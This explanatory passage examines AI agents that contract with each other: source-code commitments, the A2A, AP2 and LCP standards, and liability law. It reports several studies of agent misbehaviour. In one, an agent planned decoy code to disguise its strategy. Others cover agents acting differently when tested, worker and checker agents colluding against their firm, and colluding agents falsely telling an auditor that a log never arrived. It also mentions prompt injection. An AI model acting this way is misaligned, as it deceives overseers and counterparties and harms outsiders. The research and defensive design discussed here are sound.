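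Language models offer a rougher but more practical way to read another agent's code. They can judge what a program will probably do without proving it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library. The models had to say whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated.

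The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with gibberish. The small drop suggests that it was mostly following the code's logic. Newer models would probably do better.

Even from a perfect score, a buyer could not tell whether a strategy that cooperates with a constant cooperator does so because it rewards honesty or because it cooperates with everyone. Unlike the library's strategies, a dishonest seller's program might also be written to fool a reader.

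Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. Any coin is worth 1 point, but taking one of the other player's color costs that player 2. Each agent rewrote its program nine times after seeing its opponent's previous version. The agents had one of three goals:

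| Goal | What the agent tended to write | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: score well without deceiving or exploiting the opponent | Defenses against exploitation, and sometimes copies of the opponent's logic | Lost moderately to the other two types; every type scored best against it |
| Selfish: maximise its own score | A mix of defenses and attempts to exploit weaknesses | Strongest in the Coin Game; mixed results in the prisoner's dilemma |
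| Deceptive: maximise its own score, misleading the opponent where useful | The most attempts at exploitation, and nearly all the feints | Did not do much better than its opponents |

In one run, a deceptive agent planned to write code that looked one move ahead but appeared to follow a simple rule of always going for the best coin. It planned to use harmless-sounding names and add a decoy function that would never run. It left the decoy out of the finished program, and a careful reader could still have spotted the look-ahead. A stronger model might hide its intentions better.

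In further simulations where the better-scoring types became more common, selfish agents took over completely in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code therefore did not reliably favor the cooperative agents.

Repetition may explain much of the cooperation. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move, which don't require reading any code. We can therefore infer little from these results about a one-off deal between strangers.

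Glass ran a tournament in which each strategy was a short document in plain English instead of code. In each pairing, one player decided whether to share a sum of money or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and applied the decider's strategy. "Share if and only if the other would share with this strategy" scored best, while "always share" and "always take" came last. Two other models made the same decision as Claude in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings.

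When two copies of the winning strategy met, the text allowed both sharing and taking, just as two FairBots might at first seem free to cooperate or defect. The model chose sharing, but no theorem required it to. The strategies were binding because the model carried out whatever the document said, whereas a real firm could publish a generous document and then ignore it.

### Is this the code that runs?

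CliqueBot is two lines long, but a purchasing agent built on a language model depends on billions of numerical weights, along with its instructions, its tools and the messages it has received. Nobody can tell from reading the weights whether the agent will pay. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their "toy programs" and such models, and hope that research into models' internal workings will narrow it.

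An agent can get around the problem by writing a short program for a single deal and handing control to it, as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment did. The other side can read the program even though it can't read the model that wrote it. The program would have the same gaps as any coded contract, such as no rule for a storm or a wrong coating. Disclosing it could also weaken the firm's bargaining position. If the buyer's program accepts any price up to $11,000, the seller will ask for $11,000.

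A dishonest seller can more simply show the buyer one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but can make any move, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without disclosure, so in the pump deal both sides cheat. The proof covers equilibria in which neither side picks its program at random.

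Testing an agent without seeing its code doesn't solve this either. If a seller's agent can tell trial orders from real ones, it can honor a hundred trial orders from a buyer and then cheat on the real ones. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognize that someone is testing them.

Tennenholtz avoids the problem by assuming that a shared computer runs both programs. Two firms could approximate this in several ways:

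- A neutral company could host both programs, and both firms would have to trust it.
- The firms could put the programs on a blockchain, where many independent computers run the same public code.
- Each firm could use a chip that signs a digital fingerprint of the program it is running, which engineers call remote attestation. The other firm compares the fingerprint with the code it was shown. It has to trust the chip's maker.

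Attestation could also show that an agent is running a particular language model with particular instructions. The buyer would then know that it is dealing with the agent it tested, but it still could not predict what that agent will do with an unfamiliar order.

Even a verified program controls only its own output. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the moves they choose. If the moves are digital, such as releasing a payment or a file, the computer can carry them out directly. But if the seller's program chooses "send good parts", a person still has to pack them. Source code can therefore make a promise to pay much more credible than a promise to deliver goods. To secure delivery, the buyer still needs something like a deposit or a court.

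### Commitments that harm outsiders

Agents that can commit to being honest with each other can also commit to colluding against everyone else. In the traveler's dilemma, the pricing game that Tewolde and colleagues tested, two sellers that both charge $5 earn $5 each, but either could earn $6 by cutting its price to $4. Suppose both submit the program "charge $5 if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise, charge $2." If one seller switches to a program that undercuts the other, it earns at most $2. The price-fixing agreement therefore holds without further communication, and customers pay the maximum price.

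This program is CliqueBot applied to prices instead of honesty. It has the same logic as the version that makes the pump deal work, but the two differ in who gets hurt. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) accordingly defines collusion by the harm it does to other agents or to outsiders, whether or not the agents intended it or kept it secret. Its example is a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together and harmed the AI company Hugging Face, though the agents themselves were not clearly better or worse off.

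Human businesses make similar commitments. Many shops promise to match any lower price. If every shop does this, none can win customers by cutting its prices, so a promise that looks good for customers can keep prices high. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites 1986 research showing that such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that check each other. Suppose the seller's firm has two agents inspect each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's mistakes. Both agents are better off if neither reports than if both do, but each would gain by being the only one to report. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is collusion and the firm wants the agents to report each other.

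The researchers studied eight simple programs playing this game. When the programs could read each other fully, both sides always reported in some equilibria and always stayed silent in others. The researchers then simulated successful programs spreading through a population. From every starting mix they tried, the population ended in complete collusion.

They also varied how much each program knew about its opponent. At a transparency of 0, a program knew nothing about which of the eight it faced, and at 1 it knew exactly. A caution setting determined how sure a program had to be that it faced a suitable partner before it would cooperate. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full collusion became possible, when programs received information about their opponents' behavior:

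| Certainty required before cooperating | Transparency needed for full collusion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

With 80% certainty required, the outcome changed abruptly between a transparency of 0.47, where both sides reported in every equilibrium, and 0.48, where every simulated population colluded. When the information was about the programs' text instead of their behavior, the least cautious programs in the table needed a transparency of only 0.07 to collude.

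These exact thresholds don't carry over to real agents. They depend on the choice of eight programs, the rule for combining uncertain information, and an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full collusion, but there was no single threshold. The researchers expect advanced language models to behave similarly but didn't test any.

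Still, the work suggests a defense, limiting what a worker agent and its checker can learn about each other. This may be hard if both run on the same model, because each then already knows a lot about the other. It also conflicts with honest trade, which requires the buyer's and seller's agents to see enough of each other to cooperate. A firm that publishes its agent's code to reassure customers may also show its competitors' agents how to collude with it.

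Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see openness as a safeguard because regulators and security teams can read the code too. A regulator could easily spot the price fixing in the program above. But the safeguard works only if the agents also disclose their code to the regulator. And the deceptive agents in the study tried to make harmful code look innocent.

Language-model agents can also collude without source code. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), one agent in each pair was supposed to see a complete log before accepting the other's work. In one experiment, agents that had already colluded accepted the work without the log in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents. None of them covered for its partner, and they told an auditor that the log had never arrived. This suggests that direct questions may expose some collusion, although the experiment was exploratory and used only one model,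 GPT-6-Luna.

It may be better to intervene before collusion starts. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) separates an agent's decision to acquire a tool for colluding from its later use of the tool. A company that hosts agents' programs could act at the earlier stage by refusing to run a program that ties one seller's price to a competitor's. It would have to know that the two sellers compete, which may not be clear from the code alone.

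## Signed purchases under the A2A, AP2 and LCP standards

Few firms will let a supplier read their purchasing agent's code. A firm can instead sign records of what its agent may buy and which terms it has accepted, so it cannot easily deny them later. The pump order could use three open standards that support such signatures. A2A carries the messages between the two agents, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the buyer has authorized its agent to buy and pay, and the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) records the legal terms.

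Suppose the buyer's purchasing manager lets the firm's agent spend up to $10,000 on 500 pump parts, and the seller offers them for $9,800.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. Software reduces the document to a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The software then signs the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

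### What an agent card declares

The buyer's agent starts with the seller's agent card, which sits at a standard address on the seller's website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must give the agent's name, description, version and skills, the addresses where it accepts messages, and the protocol features and file formats it supports. The seller's card might list a skill called "take orders for pump parts". The provider's name is optional, so a valid card may not name anyone the buyer could hold accountable.

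Signing the card is optional too. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide from an open-source toolkit for building agents, explains that someone who tampers with a card or replaces it could redirect the buyer's order to a different server or advertise skills the agent lacks. In AG2's toolkit, the seller must turn on signing, and the buyer must separately turn on checking.

A valid signature does not by itself prove that a card came from the seller. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the buyer's software fetches the public key from an address given in the signature. An impostor could publish a card in the seller's name, sign it with its own key and supply the address of that key, and the signature would be mathematically correct. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises firms to decide in advance which signers they accept and what to do when a signer withdraws a key.

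### Which commitments A2A can express

When the buyer's agent sends an order, the seller's agent can open a task for it. Bhagwat (2026), in *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, counts eight states that a task can be in:

| State | In the pump order |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The seller's agent has received the order |
| Working | It is processing the order |
| Input required | It needs an answer, such as which coating the buyer wants |
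| Authorization required | It needs the buyer's agent to log in or show permission |
| Completed | It reports that it has finished |
| Failed | It could not finish |
| Canceled | The task stopped early, for example because the buyer's agent canceled it |
| Rejected | It declined the order |

These states track a task's progress but not the agents' obligations. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A standardizes only the card, the task, the messages and the task's output. None of these has a standard field for a price, a deadline or a penalty. The agents can write "500 parts within five days for $9,800" in a message, but A2A does not define what the words mean. A2A also lacks a standard message for agreeing to a request, which FIPA-ACL had.

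No A2A task state means "the seller now owes the buyer 500 parts". "Completed" could mean that the parts have arrived or only that the agent has entered the order in the seller's system. Either way, it is the seller's own report. If the buyer cancels on day three, A2A does not specify whether the buyer must pay for parts the seller has already made. Agents can add such rules through extensions, one of which is AP2.

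### Open and closed mandates

Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the current version is 0.2. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that payment systems normally assume a person clicks "buy". When an agent buys instead, the seller and the bank need another way to tell whether the user agreed to the purchase.

AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the account or card. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has found an offer, and a closed mandate approves one exact purchase.

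The manager sets the limits in the morning and then leaves the agent to find a seller. The order produces seven signed documents:

| Document | Signer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The manager | 500 parts of a given model, from any of three named sellers |
| Open payment mandate | The manager | At most $10,000, to one of those sellers, for an order under the open checkout mandate |
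| Cart | The seller | 500 parts at $19.60 each, $9,800 in total, with shipping and return policies |
| Closed checkout mandate | The buyer's agent | Approval of this exact cart |
| Closed payment mandate | The buyer's agent | $9,800 to this seller from the firm's account |
| Payment receipt | The seller's payment processor | Whether the payment succeeded |
| Checkout receipt | The seller | Whether it accepted the order, and the order number |

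The manager signs on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a screen in a banking app. This surface must not use a language model. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. If the manager stayed to see the $9,800 cart, they could sign the closed mandates directly and would not need the open ones.

Three parties check the purchase before the money moves:

- The credential provider, such as the buyer's digital wallet, confirms that $9,800 is within the $10,000 limit and that the seller is on the list. It then releases a payment token, a code that stands in for the account details.
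- The seller confirms that the agent approved the latest version of the cart and that the goods fit the open checkout mandate.
- The seller's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart.

Ordinary code must do all these checks, even if language models handle the conversation.

Both closed mandates contain the hash of the seller's signed cart, so a thief cannot use the approval to pay for a different order. The hash also lets a card network link the payment to the cart without seeing what the buyer ordered. Someone who sees the hash might try to guess the order by hashing likely carts, so AP2 requires a type of seller signature that includes random data.

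*AP2 Human-Present*, a critique of an earlier version of AP2, found that a payment could go through for an amount that did not match the cart. The hash in version 0.2 identifies the cart a payment is for, but the listed checks still do not explicitly require anyone to compare the payment with the cart's total. A faulty agent might approve $10,000 for the $9,800 cart and stay within every limit. The seller would probably notice the extra $200, but the buyer would depend on the seller to return it.

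Mandates are less likely than readable source code to reveal the buyer's highest price. Under AP2, the agent presents the payment limit to the credential provider and the payment processor only after the seller has fixed the price. A seller that processes its own payments might still learn the limit and ask for more next time.

### How well the limits hold

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Prompt injection could trick the buyer's agent into choosing a bad offer, but the credential provider would refuse a payment above $10,000. This protection is stronger than any rule in the agent's prompt because it does not depend on the agent being honest or competent.

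The limits on goods are weaker because the seller checks them. The credential provider sees the payment mandates and doesn't need to see the cart. If a dishonest seller put 500 cheaper parts in the cart and a tricked agent approved it, the payment would still be within the limit. The signed documents would show the mismatch, but only after the seller had the money.

AP2 also relies on the developer to stop an agent from using the same open mandate twice. The part of the agent's software that holds the signing key must not approve a second cart without proof that the first was rejected. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping purchases, but version 0.2 does not require them to. If the developer implements this check incorrectly and nobody else rejects the second purchase, the agent could approve two $9,800 carts and spend $19,600.

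AP2 expresses the allowed range of a payment in cents, so a $10,000 limit is written as 1000000. One example in the documentation correctly writes a $200 limit as 20000, but another gives a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents. A firm that followed the second example might enter a $10,000 limit as 10000, which would restrict its agent to $100. That mistake would only block the order, but software that read 1000000 as dollars would allow a payment of a million dollars.

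A larger problem is that the manager cannot state all of the pump order's terms. Version 0.2 defines two kinds of limit for a checkout mandate, one on the sellers and one on the items and their quantities. The seller may include a delivery date in the signed cart, but the manager has no standard way to require one in advance. A firm can define a new kind of limit, but other parties' software must treat any limit it does not recognize as failed. A rule that the parts must arrive within five days would therefore work only with sellers that had adopted the same rule.

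The quantity must also match exactly, and the agent cannot split the order between sellers. If one seller has 300 parts and another has 200, the manager would have to sign a separate mandate for each.

AP2's first version allowed more flexible requests. The user signed a description in ordinary language, such as a request for two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000. The merchant then decided whether its tickets matched or whether to ask the user to come back and choose. Version 0.2 replaces the description with lists and numbers that code can check, which makes violations easier to prove but leaves no standard way to say "close to the stage". A merchant can still ask the user to confirm.

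With AP2's standard limits, the manager can also set the dates on which payment may happen, but cannot make payment depend on delivery, which the original pump order did. The manager could delay payment until day seven, when the parts should have arrived, but payment could then go through without the courier's scan.

Version 0.2 does not cover delegation between shopping agents either. If the buyer's agent handed the order to another agent that specializes in industrial parts, the two firms would need their own way to pass on the manager's limits.

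### Who pays when an order goes wrong

Under the principles for disputes in the first version of AP2, responsibility should usually fall on a user, a merchant or the issuer of the payment card. It should fall on an AI agent only if the agent got an important decision wrong. Software has no money of its own, so this presumably meant a company behind the agent, but the principle did not specify which one.

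That version also had a table of common problems, which it introduced as an outline of how liability could be allocated. The table covered six situations, including these:

- The agent picks the wrong item and the user approves the cart. The user's signature on the cart shows this.
- The agent buys something outside the user's limits without approval. Comparing the signed limits with the cart shows this.
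- The merchant takes the money and ships nothing. The mandate and the payment confirmation exist, but there is no shipping confirmation.

Contrary to the introduction, the table gave the evidence for each situation but not who should pay. AP2 also described the table as a non-binding guide, because every payment network sets its own liability rules.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* drops the table. It explains how to verify that the mandates, cart and receipts belong together, but leaves dispute resolution out of scope. The card network or another adjudicator would compare the records with the complaint and decide. This is more modest than the first version but probably more realistic, since a technical standard cannot overrule the contracts between banks, card networks and merchants.

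In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar criticizes AP2 for tying a buyer's identity to a device instead of a person, and for giving people no way to start a return or a dispute without an agent. This could frustrate a customer who replaced a phone or stopped using the agent. They could presumably still complain to the bank as usual, because AP2's first version aimed to change existing dispute processes as little as possible.

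Google has handed the development of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that created passkeys to replace passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the contribution on April 28 and said that Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible format for proving what a user approved. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, notes that the donation helps Google stay closely involved in agent payments.

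Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop the payment specifications. These card networks also write liability rules, so they are well placed to connect those rules to the specifications. AP2 is the starting point for a FIDO standard that is not yet finished.

Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that resolving a dispute requires knowing what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. These questions all concern the buyer's side. The manager whose parts have not arrived by day six wants to know whether the seller kept its promise, and the mandates contain little evidence about that.

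### Fixing the terms with a hash

LCP covers terms that AP2 leaves out, such as delivery dates, remedies and the law that applies. It launched on June 24, 2026. Integra Ledger, the technology company that created it, oversees it jointly with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs arbitration, a private alternative to court.

Under version 1.4 of the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), a pre-launch draft, the seller publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file contains a link to the terms, a hash of their text and a note on whether the buyer must explicitly accept them. The terms can be a PDF, plain text or a format designed for software, and LCP does not specify their content.

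The seller's terms might require delivery of the parts within five days, set damages of $500 for each day of delay, and send disputes to arbitration. In the process described in the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and compares it with the hash quoted for the order. If the hashes match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the hash. Both sides keep a copy of the terms.

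On day six, the seller might produce a different version that promises dispatch within five working days. Anyone could hash both versions and see which one matches the hash in the payment record, so the buyer would not have to trust the seller's files. But somebody must have kept the original text, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

LCP has four levels, and the parties can choose how far to go:

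| Level | What it adds | In the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | Terms at a known address; going ahead counts as implied consent | The buyer's agent finds the terms and orders |
| 2. Provable | A hash of the terms | The payment record shows which version applied |
| 3. Signed | A signature that accepts the terms | The buyer's agent signs the delivery and arbitration clauses |
| 4. Integrated | Links to services such as arbitration and escrow | A third party holds the $9,800 until the parts arrive |

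At the lowest level, the seller could change the file after the sale, and the buyer would have little proof of the original. A hash fixes this with little computation and is probably enough for many small orders. A signature helps if the buyer later denies that its agent accepted the terms. Only the links at the highest level can make a breach costly, because an outside service holds the money or decides the dispute.

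The draft includes a promise of "real legal weight", but the AAA states more cautiously that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only makes it provable. Courts still have to decide whether an agent's acceptance binds its owner. LCP also never blocks a transaction, so it accurately records ruinous terms but does not protect an agent that accepts them.

The AAA has a commercial interest in the standard, since more contracts with arbitration clauses could mean more work for arbitrators. The parties can still choose another way to settle disputes, and the stewards plan to be able to hand LCP to a neutral foundation.

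### What a signature proves

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular text. Linking the key to a person or a firm takes further evidence. AP2 allows the manager's open mandates to be signed in two ways. In one, an outside body such as a bank issues a credential to the manager, who uses it to sign. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the manager approves on the company's screen. The signature then proves that the company vouches for the manager's consent, so the seller has to trust the company.

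The buyer's agent signs the closed mandates, so they do not show that anyone at the firm saw the $9,800 cart. A signature also does not show that the signer understood the terms. The manager may have tapped "approve" without reading, and the agent may have accepted a clause about "dispatch" thinking the word meant arrival.

Several things could have gone wrong by day six, and the signed records help with some of them more than others:

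| What went wrong | What the signed records can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread 500 as 50 | The seller's check should reject the cart before payment | The seller has to run the check |
| The warehouse held only 300 parts | Prove that the seller offered 500 | The buyer still lacks the parts |
| The seller sold the parts to someone else for $13,000 | Prove the order, the payment and the agreed damages | Somebody has to make the seller pay |
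| The two sides understood "within five days" differently | Prove which wording applied | Somebody has to interpret the wording |
| The seller has vanished | Identify the key that signed the cart | Somebody must know who held the key |

A seller's signature on a promise does not show that the seller can keep it. AP2's two receipts cover only the payment and the acceptance of the order, so the buyer still needs separate proof of delivery. The records are most useful in disputes over what the parties agreed to and least useful in disputes over the condition of the goods.

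*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, based on the premise that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction does not mean that anyone has fulfilled the contract. The protocol defines the messages that agents would exchange to contest a transaction and the stages of a dispute. Software could then file a claim within seconds of a missed deadline, though a person might still have to inspect damaged parts.

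The proposal's only author is Stone, of SwarmSync.AI. Stone intended the April draft to become an internet standard, but by September had resubmitted it as an independent document for information only. It expires in March 2027 unless Stone renews it.

### Endorsements and actual use

A2A has the best evidence of use among the three standards. The Linux Foundation reports that firms run it in production, and Eon describes its own use of A2A in detail. A2A is not designed to settle disputes between strangers, and neither source shows it doing so.

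The evidence for AP2 consists mostly of endorsements and demonstrations. Its sample agents use simulated payment services, and its documentation still places fully delegated purchases "in the near future". Agents already shop for real customers. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) cites Meta's figures showing that purchases by its Muse agent averaged more than $200, and mentions live agent transactions that Visa announced in July. These examples show demand for agent payments, but not that the purchases used AP2 mandates.

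LCP has even less evidence of use. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair, but the launch announcement mentions no completed sales or arbitrations under the protocol. It cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that AI agents will handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028. Even if the forecast is right, those agents might not use LCP to record their terms.

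Other groups are developing alternatives. EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, has published a draft framework for agents that pay by card. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorized the agent to do. AP2's mandates have the same purpose. The framework and AP2 may be compatible, since one of AP2's examples already uses an EMVCo credential.

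Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing another open standard with Stripe, Shopify, Walmart and others (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). According to AP2's documentation, incompatible systems would be expensive for merchants, especially small ones. A small pump maker might have to support several standards to accept the same $9,800 order from different customers' agents.

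## Liability for contracts made by software

Signed records can show what two agents agreed, but a court decides whether the agreement binds the agents' owners and who pays if it goes wrong. Legislators settled much of the first question over 25 years ago. Deciding who pays is harder, especially when a fault in one party's software gives another party a large windfall, as happened on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017.

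### Deals that no person reviewed

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that US states can adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 covers automated deals. In the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. A seller therefore cannot escape the pump order merely because its agent accepted it while everyone was asleep.

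The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which UNCITRAL (2025) later published with a guide. It is a template for legislators and has no force until a country enacts it. These are its main rules:

| Article | Rule | In the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it | The 3 a.m. acceptance counts |
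| 6 | Terms can be in code and can depend on changing data | The price can follow a daily metal index |
| 7 | An automated action belongs to whoever the parties' agreed procedure identifies or, without one, to the person using the system for that purpose | The seller answers for its agent's promises, even surprising ones |
| 8 (optional) | A party cannot rely on an automated action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known this | The buyer may be unable to enforce an absurdly low price |
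| 10 | Using an automated system does not excuse breaking a legal rule | The seller cannot blame its agent for an illegal sale |

The UNCITRAL text expressly includes non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as most language-model agents do. But the words "solely because" still allow the usual objections to a contract, including fraud and mistake.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

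In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the central issue before the Singapore Court of Appeal was mistake. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. Its software also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, the standing offers that let customers buy and sell at any time. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software, which lost its price data and stopped placing new orders for ether. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off.

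By 19 April, few offers remained. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as at risk of not repaying the ether they had borrowed, so it began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its offers on other orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price so that the software would always have one to use. He first chose a very high figure, then cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10, compared with a market price of about 0.04.

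In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. The exchange did not check whether the buyers could afford the trades, and one buyer that owned about 13.5 bitcoin sold about 3,000.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms. It cited a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant" price. The judges found that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make this statement part of the contract. B2C2 sued and won, and Quoine appealed.

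### Whose knowledge counts

Under Singapore law, one party's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void only if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Here, nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract. They held that a contract existed as soon as one program accepted the other's offer. B2C2's program was deterministic and could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the judges considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Otherwise, someone could discover another trader's mistake, leave a program running to exploit it, and claim to have known nothing when writing the code.

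The majority asked whether Boonen had known or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. They concluded that he had not. He had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he did not know of Quoine's fault. At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but this was evidence only of what Boonen thought after the contracts were made.

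The majority also found that the two customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the software did so. They had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. The court left the amount of damages to be decided later and rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

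The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought after learning of the trades and the state of the market. Any such trader would have seen a serious error, as B2C2 did the next morning. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought it unconscionable to keep an obvious windfall. He would have given the court discretion to set the trades aside, so that it could still protect an innocent third party who had bought the bitcoin in the meantime.

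The majority considered it artificial to imagine people reviewing trades that the parties had deliberately left to software. The parties could have negotiated a right to review trades but had not. This approach makes trades more certain, which matters because software can resell what it buys almost at once. B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine cancelled the trades.

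But the majority's test also favors programmers who don't think about other people's mistakes. A programmer who sets an extreme price without considering who would accept it is safer than one who realizes that only a malfunctioning program would. Even if a court finds that the first programmer should have realized this, it can help the other side only if it also finds unconscionable behavior.

### When a language model sets the terms

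Suppose the seller's agent misreads its price list and offers the $10,000 order for $40, and the buyer's agent accepts. The seller is in a better position than Quoine's customers were, because this mistake is about the price. But the seller must still show that the buyer knew or should have known about the mistake, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

The developer that trained the buyer's language model knew nothing about pump parts. The firm that built the purchasing agent may only have told it to find low prices, and the purchasing manager may only have set a $10,000 limit. None of them chose to accept a $40 offer. If a court considered only what they knew, it would usually find no relevant knowledge, and the buyer could keep the parts.

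The seller would have a stronger case if the buyer had told its agent to accept obvious pricing errors before sellers noticed them, or if an employee had seen the $40 offer and let the agent continue. The employee's knowledge would matter because the majority also considered what a person running the software learned before the contract. Firms that supervise their agents closely may therefore acquire knowledge that less careful firms avoid.

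The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. Examining a programmer's knowledge makes sense when the programmer chose the response in question, as Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin. A language model's operator usually makes no such choice, and this is a greater difficulty than the model's randomness. An operator could make the model much more predictable by having it always output the most likely next word, yet still have no idea what deals it would make.

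The agent's log might contain the sentence "This price is probably a mistake, so I should accept quickly." If a purchasing employee had thought this, the law would generally treat the employer as knowing it. A court could extend that rule to software, or it could treat the log as a document that nobody at the firm had read. The Singapore Court of Appeal did not have to choose between these approaches. The trial judge in the case expected the law to develop as disputes arose, particularly over software that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

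Mance's test is easier to apply to a language model, because a court does not have to identify who chose the terms. Any reasonable buyer would recognize $40 for 500 pump parts as an error. A price of $7,000 would be harder to judge, since it could be a mistake or a clearance price.

The optional Article 8 of the Model Law also depends on what the parties could reasonably expect or know. But it does not specify when a firm should have known something if its software made the deal while its staff were asleep. Courts in a country that enacted the article could therefore disagree as the judges in Singapore did. The parties can also agree that the article will not apply to them.

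### Tool, agent or product

Deborah DeMott, a legal scholar, argued in 2026 that agentic AI is a tool of its user, not a legal agent. In law, an agent is a person, and the principal can sometimes disown a deal that the agent had no authority to make. A tool has no authority to exceed, so its user is responsible for what it does.

The difference matters if the buyer's manager sets a $10,000 limit and the agent orders $12,000 worth of parts. If the agent is a tool, the order is the buyer's own act. Under agency law, a court would ask whether the buyer had given the seller reason to believe that the agent was authorized to spend that much. A seller that had seen a signed $10,000 limit could hardly argue that the buyer had given it such a reason. The Model Law's default rule is close to DeMott's position, since it attributes the order to the person using the system, but it leaves the legal consequences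 to each country's other laws.

Other scholars use agency law to guide the design of AI agents. That law requires a human agent to follow instructions, put the principal's interests first and pass on important information. A developer can design software to meet these duties and test whether it does, whatever the software's legal status.

The American Arbitration Association, one of the two organizations behind LCP, considers current law ill-equipped for deals between agents. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after its office experiment. This criticism is too broad on contract formation, because laws such as section 14 already recognize automated deals. It is fairer on mistakes and on how to divide losses between an agent's user and its developer.

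The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, already made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. Under the new directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

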